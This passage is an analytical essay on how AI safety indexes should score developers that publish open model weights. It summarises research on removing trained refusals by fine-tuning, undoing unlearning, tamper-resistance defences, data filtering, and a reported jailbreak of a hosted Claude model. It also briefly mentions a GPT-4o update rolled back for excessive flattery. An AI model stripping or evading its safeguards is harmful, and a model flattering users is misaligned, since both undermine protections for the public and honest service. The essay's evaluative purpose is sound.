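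Mistral also did badly on the benchmarks. Large 3 came last of the eight models with results on all four sets of safety tests (the institute had no results for Muse Spark). On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses 5,694 inappropriate requests, it scored 0.40, and the next-lowest score was 0.77. The highest score, 0.94, went to another open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM 5.1, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.93. A company can therefore release the weights of a model that refuses most harmful requests. These refusals also matter more for Mistral than for a company that only hosts its models, because Mistral's filters aren't included when someone downloads the weights.

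Mistral's last place on HELM Safety is less certain than its other three. HELM Safety averages five tests, including a test of social bias called BBQ, where Mistral Large 3 scored 0.14. Google's Gemini scored 0.00 on BBQ, but its published average of 0.87 matches the mean of its other four results, so the average appears to exclude the zero. Leaving out BBQ for Mistral too would raise its average from 0.67 to about 0.81, above GLM 5.1's 0.77 on the same four tests. This change has nothing to do with whether Mistral releases its weights, and it wouldn't affect the much larger gap on AIR-Bench.

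Mistral could also have lost points through indicators that don't mention release, such as watermarking, but this edition's watermarking entries show no visible bias against open weights. Google marks AI-written text by steering the model's choice of words, and someone running downloaded weights can switch such a mark off. The institute still recorded text watermarking for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, because Chinese rules require companies to label AI content. It found none for Mistral, but also none for Anthropic, Meta or xAI.

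The indicator on military use is more troubling because it can count uses in which the developer played no part. The institute lists, among DeepSeek's "major engagements", an autonomous military vehicle powered by the company's AI and the use of its models in Chinese military hospitals. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so these uses don't by themselves show that the company was involved. A US official has accused DeepSeek of giving the military more than its public models, which would be evidence of involvement if true. This problem doesn't affect Mistral, whose entry consists of partnerships and contracts that it chose to sign.

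Open-weight developers may even benefit from the indicator on serious incidents. Anthropic's entry includes a spying campaign that Anthropic itself discovered and reported, in which the attackers used its Claude model. If the attackers had run a downloaded model on their own computers, its developer might never have known. The entries for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral cover leaks, privacy and stolen files, but no misuse of downloaded weights. That could mean such misuse was rare or that nobody was in a position to see it.

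Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several panel members share its concerns. People with those views may be quicker to see danger in a release, which is a fair reason to want the individual grades published. But almost any panel that rated safety practices would mark Mistral down for the missing tests and framework.

### SaferAI's criteria for safety frameworks

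SaferAI, a non-profit, rates what companies promise in their safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They drew the criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

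Some rating criteria assume that the developer controls the weights. The criteria under risk treatment include commitments to "containment measures", meaning information security that prevents people from stealing a model and the model from copying itself out. They also include commitments to "deployment measures" against misuse, such as fine-tuning, filters and monitoring. Of these three, an open-weight developer can offer only fine-tuning for downloaded copies.

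Open-weight developers can more easily use the third kind of treatment, "assurance processes", which provide positive evidence of safety where containment or deployment measures aren't enough. One form of evidence is an argument that the model lacks a dangerous ability. A developer of a weak model could make that argument before publishing the weights, though the argument would need to account for what the model could do after someone else fine-tuned it.

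Companies can also earn credit for containment without applying it to every model, because SaferAI scores written commitments rather than releases. It wants frameworks to pair each risk threshold with a level of protection that developers must meet once risk reaches that threshold. A developer could therefore publish a weak model's weights and still earn credit by committing to secure any future model that passes a threshold. Like the fix proposed for AI Lab Watch, this would reward a promise that the developer may break the first time it applies.

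Even companies that host their models earn few of the available points for risk treatment. The median score is 21%, and a company that matched the best framework on every criterion would score 54%. An open-weight developer's disadvantage against these rivals is therefore smaller than the total points available for containment and deployment.

These criteria also affect the Future of Life Institute's index, which uses SaferAI's indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain but has its own experts do the grading. Risk treatment is one of four indicators in that domain. If the four indicators and the index's six domains are weighted equally, risk treatment contributes up to 4.0 ÷ (4 × 6) = 0.17 points to the overall score. If an open-weight developer could earn nothing for containment or deployment, and each counted for a third of risk treatment, it would lose 0.11 points. This indirect penalty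 would be larger than the explicit 0.07-point penalty from the fine-tuning indicator.

In Summer 2026, the indirect penalty made little difference to Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, because none of them had published a framework to assess. SaferAI rates only companies with frameworks, so a developer can stay out of its table by publishing nothing, whereas the Future of Life Institute gives such companies low grades. The penalty would start to matter if Mistral followed the institute's advice and wrote a framework.

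Meta's framework shows that a company can write a safety framework covering both closed and open releases. Staff must state early which kind they plan, and Meta commits to publishing a report on the risks of each frontier model it releases either way. The experts gave Meta a C- for Safety Frameworks, the highest of its six grades and the fourth-highest in that domain. They criticised Meta for not disclosing thresholds and for giving its board no power over deployment decisions. Meta could correct both faults without giving up open-weight releases.

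## Safeguards that do not survive release

The Future of Life Institute counts it against a developer if it releases the weights of its flagship model, because users can then disable the model's safeguards. The argument has three premises: safeguards reduce misuse, publishing the weights lets users remove them, and the developer chose to publish. If all three hold, the developer has made misuse easier and its safety score should fall.

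Whether a developer chose to release its weights matters mainly to a score for practices, which should distinguish publishing them from losing them to a thief. A risk score has less reason to distinguish the two, because in both cases the developer cannot control what people do with the copies. Developers know that users remove safeguards, and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a responsible developer should build safeguards that withstand attacks it can foresee. This weakens the defense that the blame lies with the users who remove them.

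### Which safeguards come with the download

Suppose someone asks a hosted model for help with a biological weapon. A filter may block the request before it reaches the model, the model may refuse, and another filter may catch a harmful answer before it reaches the user. If the person keeps trying, the developer's monitoring may flag the account and staff may ban it.

Someone who runs downloaded weights faces only the model's own refusals, because filters, monitoring and bans all depend on the developer's servers. A developer can publish a filter along with the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says this can be very valuable, but users can choose not to run the filter.

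A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but the user can remove them by changing the weights. Users can also undo "unlearning", in which a developer trains a finished model to suppress dangerous knowledge. Researchers have repeatedly found that a little fine-tuning brings the knowledge back.

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This safeguard survives release best because the model has no hidden knowledge to uncover. A user has to find suitable material and train the model on it, which takes more data and computing power than removing refusals.

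People can also download a model whose guardrails someone else has removed, without knowing how it was done. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with their guardrails deliberately removed. Hundreds of such versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss have appeared since its release.

The clearest evidence of real harm comes from image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. A rater who tests models only for help with weapons or cyberattacks would miss this danger.

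### The gap between guarded and unguarded models

At FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, Dombrowski and colleagues measured how much a model's safeguards hold back. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion, before and after removing the safeguards. They knew of no benchmark that pairs realistic weapons questions with expert answers, and publishing one could be dangerous. So they multiplied two substitutes:

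effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

For biology, accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Compliance is the share of 283 harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing.

Accuracy in the Llama family rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. But removing them raised compliance with harmful requests from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%. At 95% compliance, the smallest model would score 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52 and the largest 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81. With safeguards in place, most models scored below 0.05, regardless of size.

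The gap therefore widened with model size, and the Qwen models showed the same pattern. The refusals had blocked access to the models' knowledge without removing any of it. Testing only the guarded versions would have made most of the large models look about as safe as the small ones.

The scores are a poor measure of absolute danger. A model that guessed at random among the four answers and complied with 95% of requests would score 0.24. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP-Bio. The smallest Llama's 55% is thus weak evidence of knowledge, and its 0.52 doesn't make it more than half as dangerous as a model could be. The rise with size is more informative, though it comes from only two model families. The substitutes could also make the scores too high or too low. They would be too high if models are worse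 at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. They could be too low because, as Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, their small datasets may not reveal everything the models can do.

### Training refusals to resist tampering

Developers can try to make refusals harder to remove. Researchers who invent such defences often report that their methods withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same kinds of defences, even the best fail after several hundred steps.

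In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to about 8 billion weights, five of them with added defences. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model and searched for the settings that made it most harmful. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing help. They counted an altered model only if it kept at least 90% of its original score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, since a badly damaged model may be of little use to an attacker.

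Tampering could push every model above 0.74 on this scale. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90, and in a smaller trial a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93. A defence called TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But before any tampering, the defended model scored about 18% on the general test, compared with 45% without the defence. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers that ignored the required format.

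Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full range of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. One defence, Booster, did better against a deliberately weakened attack, cutting the harm score of one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Training of this kind might therefore stop careless or half-hearted tampering. A rater could give it a little credit, but has no reason yet to treat it as protection against a determined attacker. (Casper worked on *TamperBench* as well as the review, so the two are not fully independent.)

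### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering the training data has worked better. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents about potentially dangerous biology. Their stronger filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents. Even their more elaborate filter, which used a second model to check suspicious documents, took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The models trained on filtered text did about as well as the others on unrelated tests, but no better than chance on one version of the biology test.

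The researchers then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant biology text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, so a business is unlikely to undo this protection by accident.

Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning need not cost much. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of those runs would cost about $50 and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. This assumes that the attacker has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a barrier the data would be. A larger model would cost more to alter.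 If the cost grew in proportion to the number of weights, the $50 run would cost about $5,000 on a model a hundred times larger. That might deter a lone amateur, but probably not a well-funded group.

Maiwald and colleagues also ran an experiment on protein language models, which learn patterns in proteins much as chatbots learn patterns in text. They trained models with up to 3 billion weights on data that excluded viral proteins. Filtering made the largest model worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly changed its results on other proteins. Larger models lost more of their ability, although most of the loss came from a single family, the retroviruses. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the largest model's general ability with viral proteins for $47 to $79 of processor time.

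Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. An attacker wouldn't need 7,000 times as much computation to restore the lost skill. When they fine-tuned their models to recover medical knowledge, filtering was about ten times as resistant as a leading unlearning method.

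The newest method adds a step to filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of them at regular intervals during training to make the model worse at medicine. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed afterwards to match an unfiltered model of the same size at predicting such text.

| Number of weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
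|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression made the knowledge about 20 times as expensive to restore as document filtering alone, with little effect on general ability. The advantage also grew with size, which is encouraging because flagships are far larger. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text that Glarou and Jaggi used to train the model. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, the fine-tuning takes

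6 × 1.03 billion × 2.09 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations.

This would take about 40 seconds on an Nvidia H100 processor at the speed Maiwald and colleagues assume, not counting the time an attacker spends finding good settings.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the answers to biology questions, and the models answered well. An additional safeguard, trained in afterwards, prevented this, but no defence they tested worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied passages. They point out that a model adds less danger if the attacker could have found and read the same passage. The model might still help someone who couldn't understand the passage alone.

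It also isn't clear how well filtering works where harmful and useful knowledge overlap. Casper and colleagues raise this doubt about cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Even a successful filter can remove useful knowledge, since a vaccine researcher may need a model that understands viruses.

### Hosted safeguards fail too

Hosting a model doesn't prevent all misuse. Rathi and Radford note that people have found low-effort jailbreaks even against the filters that developers run around their hosted models. A rater therefore has to compare two levels of imperfect protection.

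Let D be the harm that malicious users could do with the unguarded model, h the share of that harm which the safeguards would prevent if the developer hosted the model, and r the share they would still prevent after release. The harm added by releasing the model is then

D × (h − r).

Suppose D, the harm a model would cause without safeguards, is 100 units. If hosting would prevent 90% of that harm and the safeguards that survive release would prevent 10%, release adds 80 units. If jailbreaks are so easy that hosting prevents only 50%, release adds 40. For a much weaker model with a D of 1, release can't add more than one unit, however good the hosted safeguards are.

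These numbers are invented, and FAR.AI's measurements can't supply real ones. Hosting can be more protective than those results suggest, because the guarded models in the study had no outside filters or monitoring. It can also be less protective, because the researchers measured compliance with plain requests, while a determined user of a hosted model would try jailbreaks.

There are still good reasons to expect h to exceed r. When a developer discovers a jailbreak, it can update its filters and ban the accounts involved, whereas a person with an unguarded copy can keep asking for help without anyone noticing. But how much h exceeds r depends on what the developer does with its control. A company that hosts its model without filters or monitoring gives up much of the benefit. xAI, for example, hosted its leading models but got 0% for misuse prevention from AI Lab Watch. Raters should reward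 hosted developers for the safeguards they run, rather than for hosting alone.

### Weak models and honest users

Losing safeguards matters only if the model has dangerous abilities that they were blocking. Removing the refusals from a model that lacks useful knowledge of biology doesn't help someone trying to make a biological weapon. A developer could fairly use this to argue against a deduction, but it would need to show test results for a version without safeguards, because when a model refuses a request, testers can't tell whether it could have fulfilled it.

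Developers rarely publish such results. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten popular open-weight model families released in 2025. Six described some safety-related data curation, two of them in three sentences or fewer. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported tampering with its model to test the risk, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. The researchers caution that a developer may have taken measures it didn't report, and that their table isn't meant as a scorecard. A rater can accept both points and still withhold credit for protections that nobody has demonstrated.

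Businesses that use open models can add their own controls, as Mistral pointed out. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia make this easier by publishing separate guard models, which a business can run alongside the main model to catch harmful requests and answers. Guard models can also protect honest users who accidentally weaken a model's refusals, which Hossain and colleagues found can happen even when fine-tuning for harmless purposes. Developers who publish guard models therefore deserve some credit for preventing accidents, but not for stopping malicious users, who can leave the guard models out.

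### What the argument supports

The argument supports a deduction that grows with the danger of the unguarded model. The deduction should be close to zero for a model with no dangerous abilities, even if anyone can remove its refusals in minutes. If a model could give substantial help with a biological weapon, its developer should lose many points for giving up filters, monitoring and account bans. FAR.AI's results support making the deduction larger as models become more capable, but they don't show how large it should be.

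Raters should also give credit for lasting protection by degree. The Future of Life Institute treats whether a released flagship has tamper-resistant safeguards as a yes-or-no question. The experiments suggest that resistance is better measured by the effort needed to overcome it, which ranges from seconds of processor time for a small model to perhaps thousands of dollars for a large one. To give credit, a rater needs to know what the developer removed from the training data, how the model performed after outsiders tried to restore it, and how much time and money the attempt took, not just that the developer says it filtered its data.

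Even a defence that is expensive to undo may protect the public only briefly. Once someone has restored the missing knowledge and shared the altered model, everyone else can download it. A defence should therefore earn only modest credit unless it is so expensive to undo that few people could do it.

Developers that host their models should be able to earn the same credit, because a model that never learned the dangerous material can't provide it from memory even if someone jailbreaks the developer's filters or steals the weights.

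## Releases that cannot be withdrawn

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take the model back. People can copy the files and share them, and the copies keep working whatever the developer later decides. NTIA's *Public Safety* points out that nobody can feasibly reverse such a release, any more than they can recall other data from the internet.

Irreversibility is a separate problem from the removal of safeguards. A model might seem harmless enough at release to need no filters or monitoring. If the developer later learns that this judgment was wrong, it still can't withdraw the model or make anyone install a corrected version.

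Developers can misjudge a model's risks because their tests miss something, or because other people add a skill after the release. The NTIA cites a comment from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security about Evo, an open model trained on DNA. Less than a month after its release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. Those viruses aren't known to cause disease, but the example shows how quickly other people can take a model beyond what its developer tested. Özcan and colleagues warn that people may realise a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after it has been released and misused.

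The release of one of the largest models can be partly reversed, because data centre operators can refuse to run the model if it proves dangerous. This would cut off many users, but not a government or company with its own hardware.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable's users regained access on 1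 July.

The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

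Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but it also changed the product by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

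If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, the order could have shut down the company's own service but not the copies people had already downloaded. Anthropic also could not have added the new classifier to those copies. Hosting also made it possible to restore access gradually. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, before general access to Fable resumed.

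The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a widely used hosted model within hours, but not that doing so prevented any harm. If Anthropic is right about the vulnerabilities, the withdrawal may have prevented very little. Customers lost a service they were using, and NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) mentions critics who said the shutdown gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. A developer can also withdraw a hosted model by mistake, whereas a business running downloaded weights on its own machines wouldn't face this kind of interruption.

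### What the ability to withdraw is worth

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model is useful for two periods. Open release brings the public a benefit of 10 per period, while hosting brings 8 because fewer people can adapt the model. With probability p, the model proves dangerous and does harm of 60 in each period when people can use it. Nobody discovers the danger until the end of period one. A developer that hosts the model then withdraws it, but a developer that released the weights can't.

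Open release brings a total benefit of 20 and, with probability p, harm of 120. Its expected value is

20 − 120p.

Hosting is worth 8 − 60p in period one. In period two it brings 8 if the model is safe and nothing if the developer has withdrawn it, so the total is

(8 − 60p) + 8(1 − p) = 16 − 68p.

Hosting is better when 52p exceeds 4, or when the chance of danger, p, is more than one in thirteen. Below that, the extra benefit of open release outweighs the risk of being unable to correct a mistake.

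This example assumes that a dangerous model does the same harm in period one whether it is hosted or open, which leaves out the loss of safeguards. The ability to withdraw the hosted model is worth 52p, because withdrawal prevents harm of 60 but gives up a benefit of 8. This is about 0.5 when p is 0.01 and 10.4 when p is 0.2. A constant penalty for irreversibility would therefore be too harsh on the safer release, too lenient on the riskier one, or both. The penalty should grow with the chance that someone discovers a serious danger too late.

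Any deduction for releasing weights should also depend on how much harm the model could do. If a dangerous model did harm of only 6 per period against a benefit of 8, a developer hosting it would have no reason to withdraw it, so the ability to withdraw it would be worth nothing.

A developer can also host the model for period one and publish the weights only if no danger appears. This is worth

(8 − 60p) + 10(1 − p) = 18 − 70p.

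The table compares the three choices.

| Chance of danger (p) | Open from the start | Hosted throughout | Hosted, then open if safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 17.6 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| 0.05 | 14.0 | 12.6 | 14.5 |
| 0.10 | 8.0 | 9.2 | 11.0 |
| 0.20 | −4.0 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

Waiting is better than immediate release once p exceeds 0.04. It is also better than permanent hosting unless the model is certain to be dangerous, but only because the example assumes that one period of hosting always reveals the danger. Mistral and Moonshot hosted their models for a few weeks before publishing the weights. That might be long enough to reveal an easy jailbreak, but probably not a danger that depends on months of fine-tuning by outsiders.

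A delay can also give defenders time to prepare, for example by using the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical study of when to release weights, treats the value of this head start as depending partly on whether attackers can use another model in the meantime and on how many defenders get access. A rater should therefore check what a developer did during the delay before giving credit for waiting.

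Testing before release can also change which choice is best. Suppose that 10 out of 100 similar models are dangerous and that tests catch 7 of them. Of the 93 that remain, 3 are dangerous, so p falls from 0.10 to about 0.03. This changes immediate release from the worst of the three choices to the best.

For open weights, useful tests include deliberately fine-tuning the model for dangerous tasks. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI said it had tested gpt-oss this way on biological and cyber tasks. Z.ai appears to have said that it tested its model this way only for deception and autonomy. If Z.ai did leave out biology and cybersecurity, a rater should worry more that dangerous capabilities in those areas will be discovered only after release.

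### When hosting gives less control

The example assumes a developer that hosts its model always withdraws it if it is dangerous, but the developer may disagree that the model is dangerous or may not want to lose the revenue. Anthropic suspended Fable because of a government order, and Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily. If a developer withdraws a dangerous hosted model only half the time, the ability to withdraw is worth 26p instead of 52p, and p has to exceed about 0.15 before hosting is better than open release.

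In 2025, OpenAI voluntarily rolled back a GPT-4o update after finding that it was overly flattering. The Future of Life Institute asks companies whether they can return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours, and whether they have tested this. Z.ai appears to have answered yes to both. But Z.ai publishes the weights of its flagship model, so a rollback would change only the copies on servers it controls. A rater can give Z.ai credit for being able to correct its hosted service, but shouldn't treat that as the ability to withdraw the model.

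A developer can also lose control of a hosted model if someone steals the weights, since the thief can keep using them after the developer closes its service. In the example, suppose there is a 20% chance that stolen copies of a dangerous model do the full harm of 60 in period two. Hosting is then better only when p exceeds 0.1. This assumption may favor open release too much, since a thief might keep the files secret, whereas published weights are available to everyone.

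A rival can also train its own model to imitate the answers of a hosted model. Withdrawing the hosted model stops further copying but doesn't affect the imitation. How much this matters depends on whether the imitation learned any dangerous skills the original had, which the original developer's filters may have made difficult.

These possibilities weaken the argument for hosting, but they do not make hosting equivalent to release. They are also hard for raters to assess because, according to the Future of Life Institute, companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their weights. If a rater deducts points for the guaranteed loss of control that comes with publication, but none for an unknown chance of theft, developers that host their models with poor security will score better than they should.

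### Old models and repeatable research

Open models usually become less important as better ones appear, so being unable to withdraw them does less harm. If people switching to other models cut the harm in period two from 60 to 30, open release in the example would be worth 20 − 90p, and hosting would be better only when p exceeded about 0.18.

A model that can give someone enough help to make a weapon can still do so after a stronger model appears. Malicious users may even prefer the old model if the new one is hosted and has good safeguards. There is reason to reduce the deduction for an old model when newer models offer the same dangerous help just as freely, or when defenders have fixed the weaknesses it could exploit, but the number of years since release is a poor measure of either.

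Permanence also benefits science because researchers who keep a model's weights can repeat an experiment years later. When a model is available only through its developer's servers, the developer can change or retire it at any time. OpenAI, for example, scheduled a version of GPT-4.1 nano for shutdown in October 2026. After such a shutdown, outsiders can no longer check a published result by rerunning the test on the same model.

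A developer can provide this benefit without publishing its flagship model's weights at launch. It could host the model first and publish the weights when it retires the service, if the model still appears safe. It could also keep an archived version for approved researchers, although they would then depend on the developer for maintenance and access. For a model with little dangerous ability, publishing the weights is simpler and gives researchers more independence.

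### How long a release should count

Nobody can undo a release, so a rater has to decide how to score it in later editions. The rater could deduct points forever, reduce the deduction over time, or count the release only in the year it happened.

If a rater with a 100-point scale deducts 8 points for each risky release and never restores them, a developer that makes one such release every year has a total deduction of 8 points in the first year, 16 in the second and 24 in the third. By the 13th year, the total exceeds 100 points. If each deduction halves every year, the total goes from 8 to 12 to 14 and never reaches 16. If each release counts only in the year it happens, the total is 8 points every year.

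A permanent deduction reflects that the copies remain available. But it would continue to lower the developer's score after the model no longer added any danger, and no later improvement could remove it. Counting a release only once avoids this but doesn't account for the main problem with irreversibility, which is that people may discover the danger years later. It would also let a developer recover its points the next year while people continued to use a dangerous model. Gradually reducing the deduction is a compromise, but a fixed schedule would reduce it even if the model turned out to be more dangerous than anyone had thought.

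The Future of Life Institute doesn't set a time limit on the releases its experts can consider. Its Summer 2026 evidence still lists Grok 1, which xAI released in 2024, but each expert decides whether a release that old matters.

How a release affects the score should depend on whether the score measures risk or practices. If it measures risk, raters should reassess every model that is still available, however old. The deduction should fall if the model no longer adds much danger and rise if new evidence shows that it is more dangerous than expected. Raters don't have time to retest every old model, so they could retest a short list of the most capable ones and review the rest only when someone reports a new danger.

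A practices score should judge the decision to release weights by what the developer knew or could have found out at the time. A developer that tested carefully and was unlucky shouldn't get the same mark as one that didn't test. The decision should count most in the edition that covers it. After that, it matters as evidence of how the developer is likely to behave, so it should count less if the developer adopts a better release process and follows it.

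Graders should look especially closely at commercial pressure on decisions the developer can't reverse. *Real Option AI* (2025) gives a theoretical reason. In its mathematical model of a firm releasing AI in stages, financing problems matter only where a step is irreversible. A developer that needs a popular release to attract investors may have a strong reason to publish the weights before it finishes testing. Evidence that someone inside the company could delay the release, and had delayed others before, would deserve credit.

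A developer's response to a danger discovered after release should also count. The developer can stop offering the files, ask Hugging Face and data centres to do the same, and warn the people most likely to be attacked. It can also hold back the weights of its next model until it understands what its tests missed. These steps should raise its practices score even though copies of the dangerous model remain in use. Its risk score should improve only to the extent that the steps make the model harder to obtain or less useful to attackers.

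## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Publishing a model's weights is permanent, but it may change very little if people can already download something just as capable. The usual name for the danger it does add is marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without the release.

The baseline is the risk that would exist without the release. People who agree about what a model can do may still disagree about how much danger its release adds, because they assume different baselines.

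### Where the idea comes from

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave the best-known account of the idea. They define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), an earlier policy brief had already suggested comparing open models with closed ones or with existing technologies. Kapoor and colleagues turned the suggestion into six steps:

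1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Present evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

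In their first example, automated searches for software vulnerabilities, the researchers judged the marginal risk to be low in early 2024. Attackers already had free tools, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open model. In their second example, sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found considerable marginal risk. People could fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, others with no expertise could then use the fine-tuned model, and there were already victims.

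Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. They didn't conclude that the studies were wrong, only that each was too little, on its own, to show that open models had increased the risk. (Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.)

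But a missing comparison doesn't show that the added risk is low. If a rater deducts nothing until someone proves that a release added danger, developers have little reason to pay for the research that might prove it.

### What US policy did with it

The NTIA relied on marginal risk in its July 2024 report to the US president. Its *Recommendations* found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting weights at the time, but also too little to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and consider acting if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It also advised tracking the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability appearing in closed models and in open ones. Restrictions work best before an open model has the capability, so closed models can serve as an early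 warning.

NTIA wrote that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with weapons than sources already on the internet. That finding is now too old to use, because by August 2025 four leading developers had said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities.

The US government has since collected some of the evidence that the NTIA wanted. In July 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 for cyber skills, days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a new voluntary White House framework, under which officials review certain closed models for cyber risk, doesn't seem to cover open models, which developers can't take back once they are released.

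### Why it counts against a flat penalty

Z.ai released GLM-5 on 11 February 2026, shortly after Moonshot released Kimi K2.5. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, GLM-5 scores 146.6 and K2.5 scores 148.2, with heavily overlapping uncertainty ranges. Anyone who wanted a model as capable as GLM-5 could therefore already download one. Yet the Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai the same unfavourable entry for GLM-5 in its safety index as any other company that had released its flagship model's weights.

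General capability is only a rough guide to danger, so GLM-5 could have been better than K2.5 at some dangerous task. If it wasn't, releasing its weights should hardly lower a score that measures risk. A flat penalty for releasing weights would lower Z.ai's score as much as if it had given the public a dangerous ability that no earlier downloadable model had.

Marginal risk can differ between releases from the same developer only a few months apart. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks at the time of testing. A flat penalty would be the same for GLM-5 and GLM-5.2, although the newer model probably added more to what attackers could do.

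Marginal risk also changes how we calculate the harm from losing safeguards. The earlier formula, D × (h − r), compares releasing a model with hosting it, but doesn't account for other models attackers could use. If attackers could do 100 units of harm with the new model but already do 95 with an older model they downloaded, releasing the new one can add at most 5 units, however good the hosted safeguards would have been.

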